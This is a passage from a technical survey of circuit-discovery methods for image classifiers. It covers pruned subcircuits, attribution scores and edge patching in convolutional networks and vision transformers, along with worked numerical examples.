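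They computed one set of scores from terrier patches and another from metal patches, and pruned a subcircuit for each. This time they measured the difference between the activations before and after pruning, divided by the average original activation, so changes in scale and offset counted. Each subcircuit preserved the response to its own category at sizes too small to preserve the response to the other. If the unit detected one property shared by both categories, the two responses would have weakened together. The subcircuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer, where channels detect simple lines and spots, but differed more in later layers.

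As a control, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the terrier and metal patches, split them at random into halves, and pruned a subcircuit for each half. These two subcircuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the response to the other half, so the pruning procedure doesn't produce a separation by itself. They found the same kind of separation in a unit that responds to monkey faces and written text. But they had searched for units whose top images fall into distinct clusters, which favours units that will separate. The experiment therefore shows that some polysemantic units combine separate computations, but not how many do.

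### A circle detector that rejects corners

Even a unit with a single meaning can have separable parts. Unit 53 in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer responds to concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues showed it quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and angles, and nearly all of them excited it. They then pruned the network to a subcircuit for a single arc. This subcircuit still responded to arcs of every size, but only near the original angle. A subcircuit for an arc at another angle behaved the same way, and the two shared less than a tenth of their combined kernels. The circle detector's excitation therefore comes from parts that each respond to arcs near one angle, whatever their size.

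They repeated the experiment with right-angled corners. Corners pushed the unit's activation, measured before the ReLU, below zero at every size and angle. A unit that only added up evidence for curves would respond weakly to a corner, because a corner runs along the same line as an arc at both ends. The inhibition also split into separate subcircuits for different corner angles. Without it, the unit would respond to squares as well as circles. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 similarly use negative weights to suppress responses to the wrong shapes. Here the analysts found the inhibition by pruning and drawing test images, with no prior knowledge of what the earlier channels detect.

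### Sorting one unit's images by their causes

Hamblin and colleagues already knew the two categories when they pruned for them. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, found the categories and the circuits together. The nodes in their graphs are neurons (channels, in these networks), and the edges are shares of a later neuron's activation that a scoring rule assigns to neurons in the layer below. In the experiments they went back only one layer, using

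$$R_i = A_i \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i},$$

where $A_k$ is the activation of the neuron under study and $A_i$ that of a neuron below it. For each neuron they took the 100 images that activate it most, computed one list of $R_i$ values per image, and sorted the lists into two clusters. Each cluster then counts as a "virtual neuron", and a new image goes to the cluster it resembles more. One neuron in a ResNet split into hairy dogs and mazes, another into printed letters and orcas.

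Clustering the images by the layer's activations would be simpler, but activations reflect everything in the photograph. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, and its top images differ in whether they also contain aeroplanes or boats. The activations differ between these images, while the $R_i$ values mostly leave out what the neuron doesn't use. When cropped image patches were compared using CLIP, the groups from PURE scored as more coherent than those from activations. But CLIP is an imperfect measure, since it separated toy windmills from dog ears for a neuron that apparently detects triangles and so didn't need splitting. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, only a few hundred of 2,048 neurons gained much from splitting.

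The virtual neurons exist only in the analyst's records, since the network still has one channel where it had one before. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, put the split into the network itself. They divide a channel's incoming connections into those that matter mainly for concept 1, those that matter mainly for concept 2, and the rest. If $c_1$, $c_2$ and $s$ are the contributions of these groups, three new channels compute $s + c_1$, $s + c_2$ and $s$, and the network combines them as

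$$(s + c_1) + (s + c_2) - s = s + c_1 + c_2,$$

which is the original activation, so the predictions stay the same. One ResNet-50 channel for digital clocks and cauliflowers became two channels that people can inspect with ordinary tools. Over all the channels they split, the channel for the concept in the image averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation, and the other averaged −9% or −21%. The method handles two concepts at a time and needs them to belong to different classes, so it suits late layers best. *DUNE* (2026) pursues the same aim of separating a neuron's meanings without losing accuracy.

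### Tracing a concept from a few examples

An analyst who wants the circuit for "car" may not know which unit to start from. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start from example images instead, and look for channels whose activations depend on one another from layer to layer while the network processes those images. They call this dependence functional connectivity, a term from brain research. Their nodes are channels, and an edge from channel $m$ to channel $n$ in the next layer has the score

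$$\text{attr}(m,n) = |a_m| \cdot \frac{\partial \lVert a_n \rVert}{\partial a_m},$$

averaged over the examples. This is activation times gradient again, but the target is the next layer, not one chosen unit. The search, called Cross-Layer Attribution, then runs as follows:

1. Choose how many channels, $k$, the circuit will have in each layer.
2. In the first layer under study, pick the $k$ channels with the largest total score to the whole next layer.
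3. Moving forward, pick the $k$ channels in each layer that receive the largest total score from those already chosen in the layer before.
4. Sweep backward and forward through the layers, picking again each time by the scores to chosen channels only, until the selection stops changing.

The sweeps correct a poor first guess. Suppose $k = 1$, and channel A has scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0 to channels P, Q and R, while channel B has 2.5 to P and 0 to the others. The first round selects A because its total of 3.2 is higher than B's 2.5, and A's highest score then selects P. On the way back, B replaces A because it has the stronger connection to P.

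Given 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, with $k = 5$, the program found all four units of the car circuit that researchers had worked out by hand from InceptionV1's weights. It also found other car-selective channels missing from the hand-drawn diagram.

Rajaram and colleagues built a dataset called CatFish to test the method where the right answer was known. Each image places two ImageNet photographs side by side or apart on a plain background, and the label names both, as in "tabby-pajama". Ten categories give 20 pairs. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on the pairs and traced a circuit for each single concept in the network's last three layers, using 25 images that show the concept twice. Then they set the circuit's channels in the first of these layers to zero. In the next layer, they restored all channels outside the circuit to their normal values, so only the circuit's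 own channels could change.

As expected, cutting the tabby circuit lowered accuracy only on the classes that contain a tabby. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly because the network made fewer false tabby predictions. Cutting the most active channels also had an effect, but a much smaller one than cutting those chosen by Cross-Layer Attribution. Cutting random channels or those with the largest weights had almost no effect. When the researchers cut the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it still recognized the loafer but not the car, and spread its probability about evenly over all the loafer classes.

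This is easier with CatFish than in ordinary recognition, because CatFish's labels reward a network for handling the two halves separately. The concepts are less clearly divided in a photograph of a car on a road.

The last experiment addressed a weakness in CLIP, which is easily misled by text in an image. For example, it may classify an apple with a paper label saying "iPod" as an iPod. Rajaram and colleagues had CLIP tell red traffic lights from green ones while text on the image named the wrong colour, and it was right only 3% of the time. They traced a text circuit using ImageNet photographs with the words "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" printed over them, then set that circuit to zero. In the best case they report, removing 6% of the edges in one layer raised accuracy to 87%.

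Guessing between two colours would give 50%, so the edited network was using the lights. But the researchers extracted the circuit using the same two phrases that appeared in the attack, and they tried several layers and circuit widths. The result is good evidence that the circuit carries the misleading text, but weaker evidence for a general defence against writing in images.

Rajaram and colleagues saw the fixed number of channels per layer as the method's main limitation. A fixed number doesn't suit a concept that needs three channels in one layer and thirty in the next.

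### One set of gates per image

Years earlier, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018), had looked for a separate subnetwork behind each prediction. They multiplied every channel by an adjustable number, its gate, and tuned the gates for one image at a time to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x; \Lambda)\big) + 0.05 \sum_k |\lambda_k|, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

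The first term keeps the gated network's class probabilities close to the original ones, whether or not the original prediction was right. The second pushes gates towards zero. Channels with open gates are the nodes of the "critical data routing path". The edges join the open channels of successive layers, but the method doesn't score what passes along them.

VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, kept the same top prediction with an average of 13.5% of its channels, compared with about 89% when a program removed the channels with the smallest weights or activations first. Switching off the most important 1% of the path's channels, or 0.13% of the whole network, cut accuracy by 34%. Wang and colleagues also used the gates to detect adversarial images, which carry faint noise designed to cause a particular mistake. The gates for such an image resembled those for the original photograph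 in early layers and those for the false class in later layers.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found a flaw in this approach. A small subnetwork can reproduce a prediction by using neurons that were inactive in the full network. Suppose a neuron receives +2 from one channel and −3 from another, so the ReLU sets its output to zero. Pruning the inhibiting channel raises that output to 2, and the pruned network may then reach the same prediction through a path the original network didn't use.

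As an extreme case, Khakzar and colleagues wrote an algorithm that always removes active neurons before silent ones. When it had cut VGG-16 to 10% of its neurons, about 69% of those left had been silent on the original image. With the method of Wang and colleagues, about 8% had been silent, and the share was higher when the gates started at random values instead of 1. Matching the output is therefore too weak a test. Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing neurons by their estimated contribution in the intact network. One of their two scores, the magnitude of activation times gradient (as in ActGrad), is always zero for a silent neuron.

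### Concepts as nodes

All of these methods build circuits from channels. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) instead uses groups of similar image regions, because a concept may be spread over many channels. For a chosen class, the program divides about 50 photographs into regions according to each layer's activations, runs each region through the network separately, and clusters the resulting activations. The centre of each cluster is a node. An edge indicates whether an earlier concept supports a later one. The program uses gradients to estimate how nudging the earlier layer's activations towards the first concept would change the later layer's activations. It then records the share of the later concept's regions whose activations would move closer to that concept's centre.

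The graphs show broadly how recognition narrows. In three networks analysed at every layer, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through, then fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background. One graph helped explain why a ResNet-50 had labelled a tricycle "rickshaw". The wheels and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second of four stages onward.

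The evidence is stronger for the nodes than for the edges. Suppressing a concept reduced accuracy faster than suppressing a random direction. That is a lenient comparison, because cluster centres contain some of the layer's average activity, which classification depends on for every class. For the edges, Kowal and colleagues showed that concepts with stronger paths to the class also tend to produce higher logits when the network receives only their regions as input, but they didn't test the effect of cutting an edge.

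### What later methods changed

*Granular Concept Circuits* returned to channels in 2025 and replaced the gradient estimate with an ablation. The method draws an edge between two channels if setting the earlier one to zero lowers the later one's activation enough, and if the two share enough of their most activating images. The search starts from every channel that is unusually active on a photograph, so one image yields many circuits. A picture of a scoreboard gave 17, including circuits for sky, flags and a clock, whereas Rajaram and colleagues' method would have given one. But the method discards negative effects, so it would not show the inhibition that keeps a circle detector from responding to corners.

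*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the usual procedure as scoring the edges, keeping a sparse set, and measuring that set's faithfulness at several sizes. Many methods that follow this procedure, including the one Żukowska and colleagues built for vision transformers, use activation patching instead of setting activations to zero. Anani and colleagues added guarantees of a circuit's stability when the example images change, which none of the methods from 2018 to 2024 offered.

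## Following the class signal through heads, patches and layers

The first step of circuit tracing is simpler in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. Because the residual stream is a sum, an analyst can split a class logit into one term per attention head and MLP, but it is harder to trace where the information in those components came from.

### Splitting a logit into direct contributions

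Let $r_u$ be what component $u$ adds to the stream at the class token, counting the token's starting vector as a component too. The final value is the sum $z = \sum_u r_u$. Before reading out the classes, the network normalises $z$. It subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned factor in $\gamma$, and adds a learned offset $\beta$. Only $\sigma$ ties the components together, and holding it at its value for the image gives

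$$\mathrm{logit}_c = w_c\cdot\beta + b_c + \sum_u D_u(c), \qquad D_u(c) = w_c \cdot \Big(\gamma \odot \frac{r_u - \bar r_u}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\bar r_u$ is the mean of the entries of $r_u$ and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $D_u(c)$ is the component's direct contribution to class $c$.

In this example, the stream has four numbers, every factor in $\gamma$ is 1, and the constants are 0. The readout weights are (1, 0, −1, 0) for zebra and (0, 1, 0, 0) for horse. The vectors below add up to a vector whose entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

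| Component | Adds to the class token | Zebra | Horse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting vector | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Late head A | (2, 0, −2, 0) | 2.0 | 0 |
| Late head B | (−1, 3, 0, −2) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Early head C | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | (2, 2, −2, −2) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Head C writes only to the patches, so its direct contribution is zero. But suppose head A's whole output is a stripe signal that head C put into a patch vector. Without head C, head A has nothing to copy, the sum becomes (0, 2, 0, −2), and $\sigma$ falls to 1.41. The zebra logit drops to 0, the horse logit rises to 1.41, and the prediction changes. The evidence for a horse is the same, but its logit rises because the normalisation divides by a smaller $\sigma$. With $\sigma$ held at 2, as in the table, the horse logit would be 1.

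### The last four attention layers of CLIP

In CLIP, the text vector for a class plays the role of $w_c$. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the image vectors of three OpenCLIP models this way. They then replaced selected direct contributions with their averages over ImageNet and measured how much accuracy fell. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs at once lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L and by about 3 points in the smallest model. Replacing the direct contributions of all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically.

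The answer therefore reaches the class token mainly through the last four attention layers. The other layers may still be needed, because every component in this experiment fed the later ones as usual, like head C in the example. Gandelsman and colleagues left such indirect effects out of their analysis.

A head's contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so sentences can describe it. The TextSpan algorithm starts from 3,498 ChatGPT-generated image descriptions. For each head, it picks the description along which the head's outputs vary most from image to image, removes that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. With only 60 descriptions kept per head and everything else replaced by its average, ViT-L still reached 72.8% accuracy.

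Some heads had a clear theme. The top descriptions for one were an arch, a triangle and an oval, and other heads dealt with colours, letters, places or the number of objects. Others had no clear theme, such as a head in layer 20 whose list began with a police car, Laos and a remote alpine chalet. TextSpan always returns the best matches in its pool, so a list of descriptions doesn't prove that a head has a role. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) extends the labelling to six CLIP models. It reports lower entanglement scores, which mean more clearly separated heads, for the two larger models (0.34 and 0.36) than for the other four (0.44 to 0.54).

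Gandelsman and colleagues tested the heads' roles on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP tends to misclassify water birds on land and land birds on water. They took the heads whose descriptions concerned location and replaced their direct contributions with averages. The table gives percentage accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background.

| Model | Unchanged | Ten random heads averaged (best of five tries) | Location heads averaged |
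| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

The location heads beat the best random choice of heads in every model, which supports their labels. But in ViT-L the best random choice gained 10 points, compared with 25 for the location heads, so some of the improvement may have little to do with location.

### What attention weights leave out

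The same arithmetic extends to single patches. Apart from the normalisation, the direct contribution that a head carries from patch $t$ to the class token is

$$A_{\mathrm{cls},t} \; \times \; w_c\cdot (W_O W_V x_t).$$

The first factor is the attention weight. The second depends on what the patch vector contains and on what the head extracts from it. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a patch of grass and 0.2 to a patch of stripes, and the second factor is 0.1 for the grass and 3 for the stripes. The stripes then contribute 0.6 to the zebra logit and the grass only 0.08, but a map of the attention weights would highlight the grass.

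Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, uses only the weights but follows them through all the layers. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $A_\ell$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent what the residual stream carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \tilde A_L\, \tilde A_{L-1} \cdots \tilde A_1, \qquad \tilde A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I).$$

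The class token's row of $R$ contains each patch's share. If the class token gives patch 2 a weight of 0.4 in the last layer, and patch 2 gives patch 1 a weight of 0.5 in the layer before, halving both weights means this route adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to patch 1's share.

Rollout includes indirect routes, which a single layer's attention map misses. But it counts all heads equally, ignores the MLPs and the second factor above, and gives the same map for every class. Gandelsman and colleagues compared rollout, raw attention and their own map of direct contributions with hand-drawn object outlines on ImageNet photographs. Rollout correctly classified 60.6% of pixels as object or background, compared with 65.7% for raw attention and 75.2% for their map. This is only a partial test, since a network may rely on the background.

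Even the full product shows only what a head wrote, so an analyst needs causal tests of the connections to find out whether later layers used it.

### Reading a class at every patch

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, looked for class information before it reaches the class token. They took the weights that turn the final class token into class logits and applied them to every patch vector at every layer. A patch scores 1 if the correct class has the highest logit of the 1,000 classes, and loses 1/1,000 for each class that ranks above the correct one.

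Average scores rose through the layers in all seven supervised transformers tested. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, a ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches, the correct class ranked first at 60.7% of patches, even though training applies the readout only to the class token.

When the researchers stopped patches in ViT-B/32 from attending to one another, the figure fell to 0.12%, about what random guessing would give. Stopping patches from attending to the class token didn't change the figure. Patches in this network therefore build up class information from one another.

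Some of the class signal comes from the object's surroundings. The correct class ranked first at 71.9% of patches on the object and 56.2% of those around it. When the researchers deleted the object's patches from the input, the correct class still ranked first at 38.7% of the surrounding patches. When they deleted the surrounding patches instead, the figure for the object's patches fell to 44.7%.

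Joseph applied a similar readout to a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. In the final layer, the cat's patches were read as "cat" and the toilet's as "toilet", so the readout roughly segmented the image. The readout before layer 9 already indicated an animal, but a dog rather than a cat, and "cat" appeared one layer later.

Vilas and colleagues also found that attention layers add weak class information to many patches from early on, while MLPs add stronger class information shortly before the end. This seems to conflict with the tiny direct contribution of MLPs in CLIP. The two results are compatible if late MLPs write class information into the patches and the last attention layers carry it to the class token, though the studies used different networks.

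At some layers, trained probes decoded the class more accurately than this readout, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered for the network's decision, which is the usual weakness of probes.

### Traffic between patches and the class token

A low readout score doesn't prove that a patch lacks class information, because patches and the class token may store it in different directions. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the class-token and patch vectors are at each step inside a layer. Attention made them more alike, as expected, but the normalisation just before attention pushed their cosine similarity down to around zero or below in both supervised and self-supervised models. The normalisation can do this because it scales each dimension by a separate learned factor,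 and the class token and patches have their largest entries in different dimensions. The effect was strongest in the early and late layers.

In some large models, a few patches do depend on the class token. These background patches, often nearly uniform, come to hold information about the whole image and attract much of the class token's attention. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) call them rogue tokens in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* and trace how they form in the 24-layer DINOv2-L. Between layers 13 and 15, these patches attend unusually strongly to the class token, with an average weight of up to 0.40. Their vectors start to lengthen sharply at about layer 17. The class token begins to attend heavily to them only around layers 18 to 20.

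Ma and colleagues then capped the attention weight that any patch could give to the class token and spread the excess over the patches in proportion to their existing weights. As they lowered the cap from 0.3 to 0, the average length of the rogue vectors fell steadily, from 523 without a cap to 124. The class token's attention to the rogue tokens, which the cap did not directly limit, fell by 60%. This graded response is good evidence that the patches' attention to the class token helps create rogue tokens. It can't be the only cause, because the rogue vectors were still about 2.5 times as long as those of ordinary background patches when the connection was fully blocked.

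Rogue tokens make circuit diagrams harder to interpret when units are labeled by their position in the image, because a patch of empty sky that carries a "zebra" signal may only be storing information gathered elsewhere.

### Which patches belong together

An object usually covers many patches, and a photograph may contain several objects, so a signal for which patches belong together would be useful. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to judge from two patch vectors $x$ and $y$ whether they lie on the same object. The best probe computed

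$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\big),$$

which has the same form as the match between a query and a key in attention. It was right for 90.2% of pairs in DINOv2-L, 84.2% in a supervised ViT-L, 82.9% in CLIP and 76.3% in MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden patches. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6%. On a test image with three red cars and a red boat, early layers grouped similar surfaces, middle layers grouped the patches of each car, and later layers grouped all the cars together.

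Much of this signal depends on distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that such probes recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 or more. The signal between distant patches levelled off above zero, and the remainder seemed to follow the object's class more than the individual object. Probes were 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and plain similarity between the vectors accounted for less than half of that gap. The main object in an ImageNet photograph often fills much of the frame, so the signal may be weak where a classifier would need it.

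There is less evidence that networks use the signal. In middle layers it correlated modestly with attention weights (0.16 and 0.20). When Li and colleagues shuffled the binding part of the vectors among patches, a segmentation score fell from 44.1% to 39.2%. But this result relies on the probe to separate binding from everything else in the vector. They didn't test classification, and they acknowledge that they did not establish a causal role in any task.

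### Comparing two objects

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, obtained stronger causal evidence from a more artificial task. They fine-tuned transformers to judge whether two objects matched in both shape and colour. In a 12-layer CLIP model, attention within each object peaked at layer 3 and attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6. In a harder version, where the network judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, attention peaked first within objects, then between the two objects in a pair, and finally between pairs.

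To find out what information moved, the researchers searched for one set of directions that encoded an object's colour and another that encoded its shape. In the early layers, they could replace one property with its value from another image without changing the other, and the network's answer changed accordingly. This failed from layer 5 onward, presumably because the network had already compared the objects.

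In the harder task, they found directions for "same" and "different" that did not depend on the particular shapes or colours. Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 made the network treat the pair as different. Adding the direction that already fitted the pair had little effect.

A transformer trained from scratch lacked these two stages, and it scored 76.5% on the simple task and no better than chance on the harder one. Lepori and colleagues then added two training terms, one rewarding separate codes for shape and colour and the other rewarding the staged attention. Together the terms raised accuracy on the harder task to 94.1%, but neither achieved much alone. Each object fitted inside one patch or four, which makes the images much simpler than photographs, though the attention stages also appeared on more realistic rendered scenes.

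### One influential neuron per layer

In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched the MLPs for a path with one neuron in each layer. They had first scored neurons individually and found that the highest scores clustered in a few layers, and that the pattern in a supervised transformer was nearly the opposite of the pattern in MAE. Requiring one neuron per layer makes the path run through the whole network.

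Let $a_l$ be the activation of the chosen neuron in layer $l$, and $p$ the probability of the correct class. The program scales all the chosen neurons together from zero to their normal activations and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{JAS} = \Big(\sum_{l} a_l\Big) \int_0^1 \sum_{l} \frac{\partial p}{\partial a_l}\big(\alpha a_1, \ldots, \alpha a_N\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The search uses a joint attribution score (JAS). It first picks the layer-1 neuron with the highest score, then the layer-2 neuron that gives the highest joint score with it, and so on. In ViT-Base, which has 3,072 neurons in each of 12 MLPs, the search computes 36,864 scores per image instead of one for each of the 3,072¹² possible paths.

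JAS multiplies every gradient by the sum of all the activations, so it doesn't measure how much probability the path adds. Measuring that would require multiplying each gradient by its own neuron's activation. Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 1, and constant gradients of 0.1 and −0.1. Together they add 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the probability, but their JAS is 3 × 0 = 0. In ViT-L/32 the average JAS was 1.009, although a probability can't rise by more than 1.

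The interventions are therefore better evidence than the score. For each image, Wang and colleagues set the path's neurons to zero or doubled them, and did the same with the most active neuron in each layer. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network | Most active: zeroed / doubled | Path: zeroed / doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | +0.07 / −0.33 | −2.40 / +2.04 |
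| ViT-L/32 | +0.16 / −0.86 | −5.28 / +5.02 |
| MAE-B/16 | −2.80 / −1.00 | −26.50 / +7.28 |

These are large effects for 12 neurons, or 24 in ViT-L. But the program uses the correct label to find each path, so doubling amplifies neurons chosen because they favour the right answer.

Images of the same class tended to share path neurons, and similar classes had similar paths. Wang and colleagues concluded that most neurons are redundant. When they kept only five neurons per layer for each class and zeroed the rest, the network still reached 54.1% accuracy. Keeping the five most active neurons instead gave 53.2%, so the path scores added little. The test also used each image's true class to choose which neurons to keep, which gave the network part of the answer.

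A path of this kind is a list of nodes. The method doesn't check whether the neuron in layer 5 receives anything from the one in layer 4. It also leaves out the attention heads, which are the only components that move information between patches.

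## Finding the connections a vision transformer needs

A list of influential neurons or heads doesn't show whether any of them uses another's output. To find out, an analyst has to corrupt only what one unit sends to one other unit. Researchers automated this test for language models in 2023. In April 2026, Żukowska and colleagues adapted it to image classifiers in a method called Automatic Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD).

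### Patching a single edge

Every component of a transformer reads the sum of what the earlier components have added to the residual stream. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ in the current run, and $\tilde z_u$ its stored output from a run on the corrupted image. To patch the edge from $u$ to $v$, the analyst swaps one term in the sum that $v$ reads:

$$\mathrm{in}_v' = \mathrm{in}_v - z_u + \tilde z_u.$$

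All other components still read $z_u$. Patching the node $u$ would swap the term for all of them at once.

Suppose that, given a photograph of a zebra, a head in layer 4 writes two signals, one for stripes and one for bright ground. A head in layer 9 reads the stripes and adds 2 to the difference between the zebra and horse logits. An MLP in layer 7 reads the brightness. In the first case below, the MLP's response to the brightness affects neither logit. In the second, it lowers the difference by 2.

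| Patch | Change if the MLP has no effect | Change if the MLP lowers the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole layer-4 head | −2 | 0 |
| Edge to the layer-9 head | −2 | −2 |
| Edge to the layer-7 MLP | 0 | +2 |

In the first case, the node test correctly identifies the layer-4 head as important but doesn't show which receiver depends on it. In the second, it misses the head because the two effects cancel.

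*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* evaluated circuits from five language models in two ways. The strict test kept only the edges that the search had chosen. The loose test kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one chosen outgoing edge, which amounts to treating the circuit as a list of nodes. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher on the loose test, so most of a node circuit's apparent success can come from edges the search had not chosen.

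To run a whole circuit, the analyst makes the same swap on every edge outside it. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that $z_u$ can then differ from its value in a clean run, because $u$ may itself have received partly corrupted input. If a circuit contains the edge from $u$ to $v$ but no edge into $u$, then $u$ computes its output from corrupted input alone, and the edge carries no information from the clean image. An edge therefore matters only if it is part of an unbroken path from the image to the logits.

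### How many edges there are

ViT-Base has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so each layer adds 13 outputs to the stream. A head in layer $\ell$ can read the starting vectors and the outputs of all earlier layers, so it has $1 + 13(\ell - 1)$ senders. The MLP in the same layer can also read the outputs of that layer's 12 heads, so it has $13\ell$ senders. The output node reads the starting vectors and the outputs of all 156 components.

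$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{edges into heads:} \quad & 12 \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \big[1 + 13(\ell-1)\big] = 12 \times 870 = 10{,}440 \\
\text{edges into MLPs:} \quad & \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} 13\,\ell = 1{,}014 \\
\text{edges into the output:} \quad & 1 + 156 = 157 \\
\text{total:} \quad & 11{,}611
\end{aligned}
$$

The total depends on how finely the analyst divides the receivers. GPT-2 small also has 12 layers of 12 heads, but Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in it. Their graph gives each head three inputs, for its query, key and value, so the 10,440 edges into heads count three times (3 × 10,440 + 1,014 + 157). With that division, a circuit can show whether a signal affects where a head attends or what it copies.

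Żukowska and colleagues instead gave the attention heads in each layer a single explicit input node. The 12 heads then share one set of incoming edges, which cuts the total to 870 + 1,014 + 157 = 2,041, less than a fifth as many edges for the search to test. However, the finished circuit can show that some head in layer 9 needs the output of a certain head in layer 4, but not which of layer 9's 12 heads needs it.

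None of these counts separates the patches of the image. One edge carries a sender's output at all 197 positions, so the stripe signal on the flank and a grass signal at the border can travel along the same edge. Counting edges separately for each position would give more than two million. Grouping the positions loses information, because a head can do different jobs at different positions. In a small language model that completes documentation for computer code, researchers working by hand found a head that did different jobs at two positions. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, acknowledge that their automatic search could not tell the two jobs apart.

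### Removing edges one at a time

The search by Conmy and colleagues, known as ACDC, is the model for Vi-CD. It starts from the full network and works backwards from the output:

1. Run the network on the corrupted inputs and store every component's output. Begin with a circuit $H$ that contains all the edges.
2. At the output node, patch one incoming edge $e$, run the network on the clean inputs, and record the score $m$.
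3. Drop the edge for good if the score falls by less than a threshold $\tau$, that is, if $m(H) - m(H \setminus \{e\}) < \tau$. Otherwise put it back.
4. Test the node's other incoming edges in the same way, then move on to the next node towards the input.

Once the search drops an edge, that edge carries its corrupted value in every later test. The search is "greedy" because it never reconsiders a decision, even if later removals would have changed the result.

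Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that people had already traced by hand. GPT-2 small, for example, completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges for this behaviour, and earlier researchers had found all 68. On other tasks the result depended heavily on the score and the kind of corruption. In one experiment it also depended on the order in which ACDC tested the heads of a layer.

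The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. For the zebra class in the supervised ViT-B, Żukowska and colleagues used a threshold of 0.055. If the search dropped 1,800 edges and each removal did just under that much damage, the loss would add up to about 99, enough to destroy any prediction. Most removals do much less damage and some raise the score, but an analyst still has to test the finished circuit. Żukowska and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each class and network, aiming for small circuits that kept more than 80% of the performance.

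The choice of score also affects which edges the search keeps. Under the rule in step 3, it drops every edge whose removal raises the score, however large the effect. Language models contain heads that lower the logit of the right answer, and ACDC found none of them in the name-completion task when it used a logit difference. Conmy and colleagues preferred the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full network's. This score penalizes any difference between the two, but the search still recovered these heads only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also tried keeping every edge with a large effect in either direction, which recovered the known circuit even less well.

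An image classifier probably has edges of this kind too. An edge that lowers the "zebra" logit when it carries evidence for a horse helps the network avoid mistakes, but on a photograph of a zebra it can only lower that logit or have no effect. Vi-CD uses a score based on the target logit, so its circuits may leave out such edges for the same reason.

### Estimating all the edges from gradients

The greedy search needs at least one run of the network per edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP):

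$$\mathrm{EAP}_{uv} = (\tilde z_u - z_u)\cdot \nabla_{\mathrm{in}_v}\, m(x).$$

Like ActGrad, the score for kernels in convolutional networks, EAP uses a gradient and assumes that the response stays linear over the whole change. To estimate an edge's effect, EAP multiplies the gradient by the change that patching would make to the input of $v$. The circuit consists of the edges whose estimates are largest in absolute value.

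The saving is large because edges share these factors. ViT-Base has 157 senders and 157 receivers, counting each head separately. One run on the clean image, one on the corrupted image and one backward pass for the gradients provide the factors for all 11,611 products.

The assumption of a straight line fails when a receiver is saturated, meaning that it already gets more of a signal than it can use. Suppose an edge carries a stripe signal $s$, which is 5 on the clean image and 0 on the corrupted one, and the receiver passes it on to the zebra logit only up to a limit:

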